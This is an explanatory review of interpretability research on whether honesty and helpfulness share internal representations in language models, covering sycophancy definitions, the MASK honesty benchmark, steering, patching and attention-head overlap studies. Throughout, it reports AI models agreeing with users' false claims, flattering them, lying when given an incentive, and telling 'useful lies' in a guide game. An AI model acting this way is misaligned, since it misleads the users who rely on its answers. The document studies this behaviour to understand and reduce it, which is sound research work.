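# Whether honesty and helpfulness share internal representations in language models

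## What honesty, helpfulness and a shared representation mean

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they adjust the model using sample answers, human preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). They generally want the assistant to be both honest and helpful. Usually one answer meets both goals, since someone who asks when the train leaves wants the real time. The goals conflict when the user is wrong or hopes for a pleasing answer that the facts do not support.

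Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone how a model handles that conflict, but they can also read the numbers it computes on the way to its answer and change those numbers while it runs. This work matters in practice because a developer who trains a model to flatter less may also make it colder, or slower to accept a correction. The side effect could be an accident of the training data, or it could happen because the traits rely on the same internal parts. Telling these explanations apart depends heavily on what "honest", "helpful" and "same" mean.

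### A false sum

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user says they believe that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's view. The model calls the user brilliant and answers 5. In the cases the paper covers, the same model gives the right answer, 6 in this example, when the user asks neutrally.

Honesty is saying what the model itself represents as true, while truthfulness is saying what is true. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) takes this distinction from earlier work on AI deception. The answer 5 is both dishonest and untruthful, but an answer can be one without the other. Suppose a model had learned bad arithmetic and represented the answer as 5. Saying 5 would then be honest but untruthful, and saying 6 because the user seemed to want it would be truthful but dishonest. Truthfulness depends on knowledge as well as honesty, so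 a test of facts cannot replace a test of honesty.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built about 1,500 test cases to measure honesty separately from accuracy. For each case, they ask the model a factual question three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They count consistent answers as the model's belief, by which they mean only an answer that is stable without pressure, and they leave aside whether models believe things as people do. Another prompt then gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. The model lies if its statement contradicts its belief, while its accuracy depends on whether its belief matches the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87) and honesty fell (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before,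 but it is still true that a larger model can look more honest on a quiz merely because it knows more.

The neutral question, however, only shows what the model represents without pressure from the user, and the false sum involves such pressure. The user's "5" may change the computation so early that, by the time the model answers, nothing inside it represents 6. The model would then be gullible rather than dishonest. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found evidence that the kind of pressure matters. When the user states an opinion, that opinion enters the model's internal state early and biases the retrieval of an answer. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different parts of the model suppress a correct answer it had already given. This suppression looks a good deal like dishonesty. Biased retrieval is harder to classify,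 and no behavioural test can determine whether it is dishonest.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or of a considered view. The false-sum example contains two forms of it. In sycophantic agreement, the model endorses a user's false claim even though it answers a neutral version of the question correctly. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrast this with genuine agreement, in which the model endorses a correct claim. The two look alike because the model repeats the user's number in both. To avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy, the team discards every item on which the model fails the neutral question. The other form is praise, here the word "brilliant", and a model can show either form without the other. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), agreement concerns whether the model adopts a position, while praise concerns how highly it rates the position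 or the person.

Sycophancy is easy to spot in arithmetic because there is a right answer. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test that works without one. It has three conditions: the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference or a self-image), the response shifts toward the cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or proper caution. For example, a student might complain that an advisor is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is surely ready for a top conference. A reply that tells the student not to bother revising is sycophantic, even if nobody can prove the introduction is bad, while one that praises its strengths and suggests checking how reviewers might object is merely kind. Warmth, real agreement and a change of mind on new evidence all count as legitimate, because none of them has to reduce accuracy, scrutiny or caution.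 Three annotators who applied the test to 48 items reached an agreement score of 0.67 on the final label, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is respectable for a concept this hard to pin down, but it leaves room for dispute in close cases.

A model may also change its answer after the user replies. Switching from 6 to 5 when the user objects without giving a reason is unsupported yielding. Switching from 5 to 6 after the user counts out the sum is rational updating. A model that never changed its answer would pass every test of yielding, even if it ignored valid corrections, so *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures both.

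### Why helpfulness has no single measure

Helpfulness is serving what the user needs or asks for, and the two can differ. A pupil checking homework needs the correct answer, 6. A tired user who wants reassurance may give a higher rating to the wrong answer, 5, with a compliment. A novelist writing dialogue for a child who cannot subtract has asked for 5 and should get it. Anyone who measures helpfulness with a single score has to decide whose judgement counts and when: the user's immediate rating, the user's success a week later, or an outsider's view of what the user ought to want.

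Studies of model internals therefore use stand-ins for helpfulness, commonly agreement with the user, updating on evidence, compliance with requests, and warmth of tone. A reply can easily have one of these without the others. A gentle refusal is warm but non-compliant, and a curt correction may be the most useful reply. If an experiment finds that honesty is linked to warmth, the result does not necessarily extend to compliance.

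Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, made an early attempt to put the two traits on one scale. They borrowed a game from cognitive psychology. The model plays a guide, and a tourist must pick one of three mushrooms. Every colour and pattern has a value, and a mushroom is worth the sum of its two values. The guide knows the values, the tourist does not, and the guide may offer a single remark such as "Spots are +1". A true remark scores +1 for honesty and a false one −1. Helpfulness is the value of the mushroom that the tourist can be expected to pick after hearing the remark. The guide's overall utility is then

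utility = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

where λ runs from 0 (only truth matters) to 1 (only the tourist's payoff matters).

A false remark scores 2 points lower on honesty than a true one (−1 instead of +1), so if it earns the tourist g more points, the guide prefers it when λg is greater than 2(1 − λ). The false remark must therefore gain the tourist more than 2 points at λ = 0.5, but a gain of 0.23 is enough at λ = 0.9.

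Liu and colleagues fitted λ to the choices of seven models, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning raised λ from 0.68 to 0.90 in Llama 2 Chat, from 0.50 to 0.85 in Mixtral Instruct and from 0.15 to 0.30 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, λ barely changed and stayed near one third. The smaller models' reasoning often led them to tell useful lies. By contrast, training on human preferences increased how often remarks were true and how often they were helpful, in both model pairs that allowed a before-and-after comparison. So honesty and helpfulness need not trade off when the model can freely choose what to say.

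They also made honesty and helpfulness conflict by giving the model one remark and asking whether it would say it or stay silent. With a neutral prompt and chain-of-thought reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo refused to endorse false remarks however useful they were. When told to care only about helpfulness, it endorsed some of them, and did so more readily as the benefit to the tourist grew. The human players had done the same without any instruction. When the researchers replaced mushrooms with housing and restaurant meals, the GPT models favored honesty more.

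In a later study, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at listeners' feelings rather than payoffs. They had language models pick what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They then fitted a model of polite speech with weights for informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about one or the other. Variants that reason first projected more concern for information than variants that do not, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be compatible with the mushroom result, in which models became less honest with reasoning, because the mushroom game counts a listener's winnings as helpfulness, while the cake task sets information against the listener's feelings. Reasoning could well favour winnings over literal truth and literal truth over feelings.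 The researchers also prompted models to make people feel good rather than to inform them. The fitted weights then showed high concern for appearing kind and little for information or the listener's actual good, as the researchers had predicted for sycophancy.

Both studies infer the weights on honesty and helpfulness from what models say. A λ of 0.35 describes a pattern of choices, and many internal arrangements could produce it, including a single mechanism that serves both traits or two that compete. Researchers have to examine a model's internals to tell these apart.

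### How researchers read and change a model's internal state

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the activation. Layers do not start afresh. They read from and add to a running activation called the residual stream. With h for the stream as it enters a layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues write the two steps as

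h′ = h + Attention(LN(h))

next h = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

LN is a normalising step that rescales the numbers. Attention consists of many units, called heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP consists of simple units, called neurons, and processes each token separately. The plus signs mean that each part adds a vector to the stream, which holds the total.

A direction is a vector in this space along which some trait or concept varies. The usual recipe for finding one is difference in means. A researcher collects examples with the behaviour and examples without it, records the activation for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

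w = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

Here x₊ runs over the n₊ examples with the behaviour and x₋ over the n₋ examples without it. The method captures everything that differs between the two sets, so if the sycophantic examples are also more cheerful, w will partly represent cheerfulness. Vennemeyer and colleagues guard against this by varying the correctness of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently.

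One can test a direction by using it as a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. An activation's score is its dot product with w, the sum of the products of matching entries. AUROC measures how well the scores separate two classes. It is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC means that the information is present in the activation, but it does not mean that the model uses it.

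Cosine similarity compares two directions by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The result depends on how the directions were extracted and from which layer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares honesty directions from difference in means with honesty directions from a trained classifier. The two methods give nearly the same directions in a Llama model, but in a Qwen model their average cosine is 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. Since two directions for the same trait can differ this much, a modest cosine between honesty and something else should be interpreted with some caution. Similarity can also change across layers. Sycophantic and genuine agreement, for example, share nearly one direction in early layers and separate in later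 ones.

Steering tests whether a direction has any effect on behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

new h = h + αw

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α weaken it. Steering can also target individual heads or neurons. If steering one behaviour also changes another, the two are entangled. Selectivity is how far an intervention changes its target without changing other behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues compute it as the change in the target divided by the largest change in any other behaviour, or by one percentage point if that change is smaller. If the target changes by 12 points and the most affected other behaviour changes by 2, selectivity is 6.

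Many different vectors can steer a model toward the same trait, so successful steering does not show that a researcher has found the only direction for that trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the experimenters added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. The average difference in effect was negligible.

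Patching tests parts of a model rather than directions. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say one in which the user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and one with no claim, then copies the activation of a single attention head from one run into the other. If the answer changes, that head carries information that affects it. Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which Chen and colleagues used to trace stated opinions to a small set of early attention heads.

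### Four senses of "shared"

With these tools, the claim that honesty and helpfulness share a representation can mean at least four things.

| Sense | What the researcher does | What counts as sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned directions | Finds a direction for honesty and one for a stand-in for helpfulness, and takes the cosine | A value well away from 0 |
| Common components | Patches or disables heads and neurons | The same parts matter to both behaviours |
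| Joint movement under steering | Adds or removes one direction and measures both behaviours | Both change |
| Joint movement under training | Trains the model on one behaviour and measures both | Both change |

None of these implies the next. Directions can be aligned without sharing components, because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. Two attention heads in different layers can add the same vector to it, one in response to a stated opinion and the other in response to an objection, and you can't tell from the sum which head added what.

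Two behaviours can also share components without both changing under steering. An attention head outputs a vector, so it can write a truth signal along one direction and a deference signal along a perpendicular one. Disabling that head would disturb both behaviours, but steering along the deference direction might disturb only deference.

Steering results don't establish how training will affect a model, because the two interventions have little in common. Steering shifts activations along one fixed direction and leaves the model's weights (its learned parameters) unchanged. Training changes weights throughout the model, in whatever way reduces error on the training examples. A developer who includes plenty of examples of proper updating may end up with a model that yields less but updates as well as before, even if every steering vector changed both behaviors. Conversely, if human raters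 tend to reward warm answers that are also accurate, training on their preferences can raise both warmth and accuracy in a model that represents them entirely separately.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine similarity between two behaviours' directions only weakly predicted how steering one would affect the other. They took 67 behaviours in three small open models, steered each one that they could steer reliably, and had another model score the outputs on all 67. Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a side effect. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in those effects, and the best of several refinements reached 23%.

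Cosine similarity can't fully predict the side effects of steering, partly because it gives the same value for A with B as for B with A, while steering toward A often affects B differently than steering toward B affects A. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found such opposite signs in 18 to 26% of pairs with significant effects both ways. A symmetric measure can't predict the sign of both effects correctly in these pairs.

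Smaller studies also suggest that the cosine between steering vectors is a poor guide to whether they affect the same behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes vectors in a Qwen model that had no effect on behaviour, although their cosines with one another ranged from 0.30 to 0.64. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five steering vectors for traits such as autonomy and deference changed much the same behaviours, even though they were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.086.

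Cosine similarity does sometimes correctly indicate a side effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60, and steering toward nervousness made the model more careless. But the side effect was only 18% as large as the main effect, while a naive reading of the cosine would suggest something closer to 60% if the two traits' scales were comparable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of personality traits in open models, calls cosine similarity "useful but insufficient". That seems about right, because the cosine can suggest which side effects to measure but is a poor substitute for measuring them.

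### Two vectors worked through

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the truth direction is (1, 0) and the sycophancy direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, −0.6. Activations that score high on sycophancy tend to score low on truth.

We can steer against sycophancy by subtracting twice its direction, which adds (1.2, −1.6) to the activation. The sycophancy score falls by 2, as intended, but the truth score also rises by 1.2, even though we weren't trying to change it.

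The rise may not be an improvement. A truth direction tracks what the model represents as true. If the push raises the truth score of every statement, including false ones, the model has become no better at telling true statements from false ones. If the push changes what the model represents as true, a change in its answers no longer shows that it has become more honest, because honesty is judged by comparing the answers with that representation, which has also changed.

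The standard remedy is to remove the overlap before steering. Take the sycophancy direction and subtract its projection onto the truth direction:

(−0.6, 0.8) − (−0.6) × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Subtracting twice this new vector adds (0, −1.6) to the activation, which leaves the truth score unchanged. The sycophancy score changes by (0, −1.6) · (−0.6, 0.8) = −1.28, which is 64% of the original effect. In general, the share of the effect that remains is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions. This share is 96% at a cosine of 0.2 but only 19% at a cosine of 0.9.

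A stronger push restores the lost effect. Subtracting 3.125 times the new vector lowers the sycophancy score by the full 2 points and still leaves the truth score unchanged. But the total push is then 2.5 units long instead of 2, and large pushes tend to degrade a model's text.

Overlaps of roughly this size occur. *ORBIT* (2026), a proposal for steering several traits at once, gives a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for concise and expert writing and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic writing. Removing these overlaps would reduce the intended effect by about a fifth.

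This arithmetic holds at the layer where the researcher intervenes, but later layers are nonlinear, so perpendicular directions can interact there. For example, the normalising step, in simplified form, divides the activation by its length. The activation (1, 2) has a length of about 2.24, so its normalised truth score is 1 / 2.24 = 0.45. The overlap-free push changes the activation to (1, 0.4), which has a length of about 1.08, so the normalised truth score rises to 0.93. The next step therefore receives a truth signal about twice as strong, even though the push was perpendicular to the truth direction. A real activation has thousands of entries, so a single push would change its length much less, but attention and the MLP are also nonlinear.

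*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) applied the same projection formula at every layer of a real model, in cases where steering toward one behaviour also brought out another. After the projection removed the overlap, the steering vector still produced its target behaviour, and the other behaviour still appeared, in one setting at a rate of 80%.

If the interaction happens in later layers, a forecast should take them into account. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unsteered text to fit a linear map of how activations change between the layer where they steer and a slightly later one. They passed each steering direction through this map before comparing it with a probe for the other behaviour. For the side effects it ranked as largest, the method predicted the sign correctly in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. This is better than comparing raw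 directions, but the method still gets the sign wrong in about a quarter of the cases that matter most.

Projection is also limited by the examples used to compute the vectors. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) applies it to warmth and sycophancy, a pair close to the conflict in the false sum. The training examples were meant to show one trait at a time, but some showed both. Making the two vectors perpendicular gave a cleaner result, but the region for answers that are warm and not sycophantic stayed mostly empty. A warmth direction built from such examples contains little information about warm disagreement, whatever its angle to the sycophancy direction.

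## The view that agreeing with a falsehood and lying use the same circuit

A circuit is a small set of model components that do a job together. On the strongest form of the shared-circuit view, a model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5 has detected the error. Some attention heads signal that the claim is false, as they would for any false statement, but later parts of the model produce agreement anyway, using components that are also used when the model is instructed to lie. Sycophantic agreement would, on this view, be dishonest in the strict sense. This would be somewhat reassuring for developers, because a detector built for lies should also catch sycophancy. The rival account is blind agreement, in which the user's claim prevents the error signal from forming.

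### A vector from opinions that changed answers about facts

An early hint came from a steering experiment in *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (Panickssery, 2023). The experiment used 5,000 pairs of texts in which a person describes their background and views, then asks whether the model agrees with a contested claim. One text in each pair ended with the answer that matched the person's view, and the other with the opposite answer. Panickssery averaged the differences in activation between the paired texts at layer 29 of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model without assistant training, and used the average as a steering vector.

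The vector came entirely from matters of opinion, but it also changed answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Adding the vector made the answers less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. For example, the model answered that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill the person it hit when the vector was added, and that the person would be fine when it was subtracted.

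Panickssery inferred that agreeing with opinions and affirming falsehoods share a cause "to some extent". She reasoned that if a model held many separate pictures of the world and treated none of them as the most accurate, pushing it toward people's opinions should not also push it away from the facts. In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), she repeated the experiment on the chat version of the model. Because a push at a single layer was enough, she hypothesised a "high-level node" that sets the priority between sounding good to the user and describing reality honestly.

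Readers raised two good objections to the first post. First, TruthfulQA questions often have two tempting answers, the popular one and the literal one, so a random vector might also switch the model from one to the other, and the post didn't test one for comparison. Second, the vector might just change how heavily the model relies on the earlier part of the prompt. Panickssery thought this unlikely, because the vector pointed toward words like "agree" and away from words like "truth" and "honesty". But her follow-up found that subtracting the vector sometimes caused factual errors by making the model more disagreeable, which one would not expect if the vector controlled honesty.

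The effect on TruthfulQA was also small. Panickssery and colleagues later measured it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), using the probability that a model gives to the correct one of two answers. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average was 0.60 without steering, 0.57 with the sycophancy vector added and 0.62 with it subtracted. The change was much larger on questions about misinformation, where the probability was 0.73 without steering, 0.57 with the vector added and 0.84 with it subtracted. On questions about religion, subtracting the vector slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer. The team called for more investigation.

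Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, directly tested the link between giving in on opinions and giving in on facts. After the model had either corrected a false claim or declined to take a side on an opinion, the user objected without giving evidence. They built one steering vector from cases where the model then gave in on a fact and another from cases where it gave in on an opinion. In Gemma-3-12B the two vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each could steer the other behaviour about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B the cosine was −0.11, and the fact vector changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector. Panickssery's inference may therefore hold for some models, but it doesn't hold for language models in general.

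### The same attention heads in twelve models

Steering shows that a vector affects two behaviours without showing which parts of the model produce them. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for the parts. The study covers twelve models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and compares three main tasks:

- **Sycophancy.** A user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?"
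- **True/false judgement.** The model decides whether an isolated statement is true. Pandey calls this "factual lying", although the model has no reason to lie and only needs to tell true from false.
- **Instructed lying.** The prompt tells the model that it is a dishonest assistant and should assert a wrong answer. The matching prompt tells it to be honest and answer truthfully.

Each task uses different trivia, so a head can't appear in two of them merely because it responds to Australia or Mozart. For each head, Pandey averages its output over the wrong-answer prompts and over the right-answer prompts (or the lying and honest ones), and takes the length of the difference:

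importance = ‖W_O (v̄₊ − v̄₋)‖

Here v̄₊ and v̄₋ are the head's two average outputs, and W_O is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream. This again uses difference in means, applied to one head at a time. Pandey then lists the most important heads for each task and compares the lists. If a model has N heads, each list contains about √N of them, so two random lists would share about one head.

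The real lists shared far more. Across the twelve models, the lists for sycophancy and true/false judgement overlapped by 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In the seven models where Pandey tested instructed lying, the lists for sycophancy and instructed lying overlapped by 25% to 74%.

| Model | Heads in model | Heads in each list | Sycophancy list shared with true/false judgement | Sycophancy list shared with instructed lying |
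|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,024 | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 | 26 |

Chance does not explain these results. The overlap with true/false judgement held up in a stricter test on eight models, which shuffled heads only within their own layer, and a second trivia dataset gave nearly the same rankings in the two models that Pandey checked. But the importance score ignores the direction in which a head writes, so Pandey also compared the heads' sycophancy vectors with their true/false vectors. Among the top 20 heads, the average cosine between the two was between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on the model. In most of the models, some heads wrote in opposite directions on the two tasks.

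The importance score is also only a proxy for causal effect. In three smaller models, Pandey instead ranked heads by patching from right-answer prompts into wrong-answer prompts. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for true/false judgement shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is still well above the 0.2 or so expected by chance, but much weaker than the overlap of 21 out of 32 found with the importance score in the same model.

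The most detailed evidence comes from path patching, which changes only what one head passes to another head or directly to the output. Across 275 such connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects of changing a connection on sycophancy and on true/false judgement had a correlation of 0.993. Correlations among all three tasks were at least 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B and nearly 0.99 or higher in Phi-4. A few strong connections can dominate a correlation, so these figures don't mean that every connection has the same role in each task. But they make it hard to dismiss the overlap as an accident of how Pandey ranked the heads.

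### What happens without the shared heads

When Pandey switched off the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model went from agreeing with wrong users 28% of the time to 81%. Its accuracy at judging statements true or false barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Switching off random heads with outputs of similar size had about a sixth of the effect on the model's preference for agreeing.

This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it fits poorly with the idea that they produce lies. If they did, removing them should make a model lie less, but here it made the model agree with more falsehoods. In Gemma, the shared heads seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a user who is wrong.

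The same goes for what Pandey calls the sycophancy direction. It is the average activation when the user is wrong minus the average when the user is right, so it could equally be called the "user is wrong" direction. Removing it from Gemma-2-27B raised agreement with wrong users from 10.5% to 100%, as one would expect if the model could no longer tell wrong users from right ones. Pandey therefore seems to have found a shared error signal. The strong version of the view also requires the parts that override this signal to be shared, and those parts remain unidentified.

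Even the error signal varies more between models than the main claim implies. Switching off the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered agreement by 61 points, whereas in Gemma it raised agreement. Pandey counts Qwen3-8B among the models that kept their factual accuracy, but it scored 50% both before and after, which is chance level on a true/false test. Qwen2.5-32B is better evidence that accuracy is preserved, since it scored 68.5% before and 67.5% after.

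In the largest models, removing the shared heads had little effect. When Pandey replaced the output of all 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their average output, agreement rose by 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of doing the same to random heads. Copying in the shared heads' output from right-answer prompts restored about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, compared with less than 1% for random heads. Pandey concludes that large models have backup pathways that take over when the shared heads are removed. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if the shared heads contributed only a small part of the behavior.

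Pandey also ran the experiment in reverse, switching off every attention head and then restoring the shared ones. Restoring just one of Phi-4's 1,600 heads raised agreement with users who were wrong from 1% to 41%. But a model with only one working attention head can hardly process the question, so its "yes" may not be sycophantic.

### Whether the overlap survives post-training

Some of the overlap exists before any assistant training, since an untuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already had 7 of 15 heads in common. The overlap also changed little between Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which according to Pandey differ only in post-training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads only fell from 57 to 51 out of 72.

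Removing the "user is wrong" direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older Llama and by 27 points in the newer one. Pandey takes the larger effect to mean that post-training hid the circuit and left it more accessible to intervention. A simpler explanation is that the newer model disagrees with wrong users much more often, so its agreement rate has more room to rise. Under both explanations, the error signal is still present and affects the answer.

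Pandey also trained two small models against sycophancy, using 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer agreed with a correct user, so that the models would not learn to disagree with everyone. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Before and after this training, Pandey trained a probe to tell wrong users from right ones and tested it on true and false statements. The probe's AUROC changed by less than 0.03 in both models. However, the training was deliberately light, and heavier training might well have a larger effect.

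Other evidence suggests that post-training does lead models to represent sycophancy and truth more separately. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes fail to detect sycophantic lying in chat models and transfer better in base models, part of a wider pattern in which truth directions differ by domain. Pandey explains the conflict by saying that probes trained on the whole residual stream pick up irrelevant features of each task, whereas a difference in means isolates what the tasks share. But according to the listed settings, Pandey's own successful probes, which reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, were also ordinary classifiers trained on the whole residual stream, so this explanation doesn't resolve the disagreement.

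### Where a stated opinion displaces the right answer

The phrase "registers the error and agrees anyway" implies that the model registers the error before it agrees. Pandey presents this as an extension of work by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who tracked the model's preferred answer from layer to layer in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions, with or without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the suggested answer was always wrong. The models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Claims of expertise made almost no difference, but putting the opinion in the first person rather than the third raised agreement by 13.6% on average.

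To see when the preference changed, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, as if the model had to answer there. This gives a score l for each option, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

decision score of x = (l_x − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for the right answer and the user's answer were similar for the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. They diverged around layers 16 to 19. The right answer scored higher without the opinion, but the user's answer scored higher with it and became dominant at about layer 19.

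When the user had stated an opinion, the model never showed a strong preference for the right answer, so this is not quite an override, despite the title. Wang and colleagues also patched activations between the two kinds of prompt, which cut sycophancy in Llama by 36% in one direction and induced it in the other. But they patched layer 32 of a 32-layer model, replacing its state just before the output. This shows that the final state determines the answer, but reveals little about how the model got there.

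Pandey's layer-by-layer results are mixed. Pandey measured the gap between cases where the model resisted a wrong user and cases where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap peaked before the final layer and then shrank, which Pandey interprets as detection followed by override. In Llama-3.1-70B, it grew steadily to the end, with no sign of a separate override. A gap between the two groups also can't show that the model ever favored the true answer in the cases where it went on to agree.

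The logit lens only detects information that is already in the form of an answer, so a model could represent "this user is wrong" without the lens picking it up. This limitation helps the shared-circuit view somewhat. The prompts also differ in what they require of the model. To answer "Am I correct?", it has to judge a claim, and it can reject Sydney as the capital of Australia without retrieving Canberra. To answer a multiple-choice question, it has to find the answer, and in Llama-3.1-8B Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion affects the last token of the prompt from about layer 12, while the model retrieves an answer only from layer 17.

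### Lying, or just choosing an answer

The overlap could arise because both tasks call for a verdict. Pandey measures activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model is about to give its answer. Gemma-2-2B usually says "no" to a user who is wrong and "yes" to one who is right, and it should likewise label false statements "false" and true ones "true". Heads that prepare a verdict would therefore rank highly on both tasks, even if they have nothing to do with honesty. When Pandey translated the shared direction into words, one end gave words like "neither" and "none", and the other gave "yup" and "agreed".

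Pandey ran several controls to check whether the overlap came only from general reuse of heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the sycophancy list shared 13 of its 15 heads with a factual question-answering task that involved judging correctness, but only 5 with a version that did not. Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic gave an overlap of 4 to 7 times chance, compared with 12 times for true/false judgement in the same model. Judging correctness therefore increases the overlap beyond what general reuse produces.

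By this standard, the evidence is much weaker for instructed lying, which shares 6 of 15 heads with sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, only one more than the control that involved no judgement of correctness. The overlaps in Qwen3-8B and Mixtral are far larger and may well be real, but without the same control in those models, we can't tell how much of them is specific to lying. The lying and honest prompts also differ in more than honesty, since only the lying prompt supplies an answer.

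Another control used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many simpler features. Of the 100 features in Llama-3.1-8B that responded most to sycophancy, 41 were also among the top 100 for true/false judgement, and 24 were among the top 100 for telling positive from negative film reviews. Pandey concludes that the shared machinery evaluates statements in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

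The best argument against the verdict explanation is that Gemma's true/false accuracy held up without the shared heads. If those heads prepared every verdict, accuracy should have collapsed. This result is also a problem for Pandey, who holds that the same heads carry the signal that a statement is false. Presumably the model can judge isolated statements without them, in which case the shared heads are not its only source of knowledge about what is true.

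Chen and colleagues designed a control that separates choosing an answer from deferring to a user. Suppose the right answer to a question is helium, labeled D. In one version of the prompt, the user says that the answer is B, and the model switches from D to B. In another version, nobody states an opinion, but the researchers swap the labels so that helium is B. The model again switches from D to B, this time correctly. An attention head that matters in both versions helps retrieve answers in general, while one that matters only in the first responds to the user's opinion.

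From layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, a head's effect in one version strongly predicted its effect in the other (correlation 0.85). In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Switching off a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely changed accuracy on neutral questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

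Pandey's method was very unlikely to find the opinion heads because it subtracts prompts with a right opinion from prompts with a wrong one. Both contain an opinion, so much of what they share cancels out. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that Pandey's heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". The effects of removing the heads are consistent with this, at least in Gemma-2-2B, where the model gives in more without Pandey's heads, whereas models without the opinion heads give in less.

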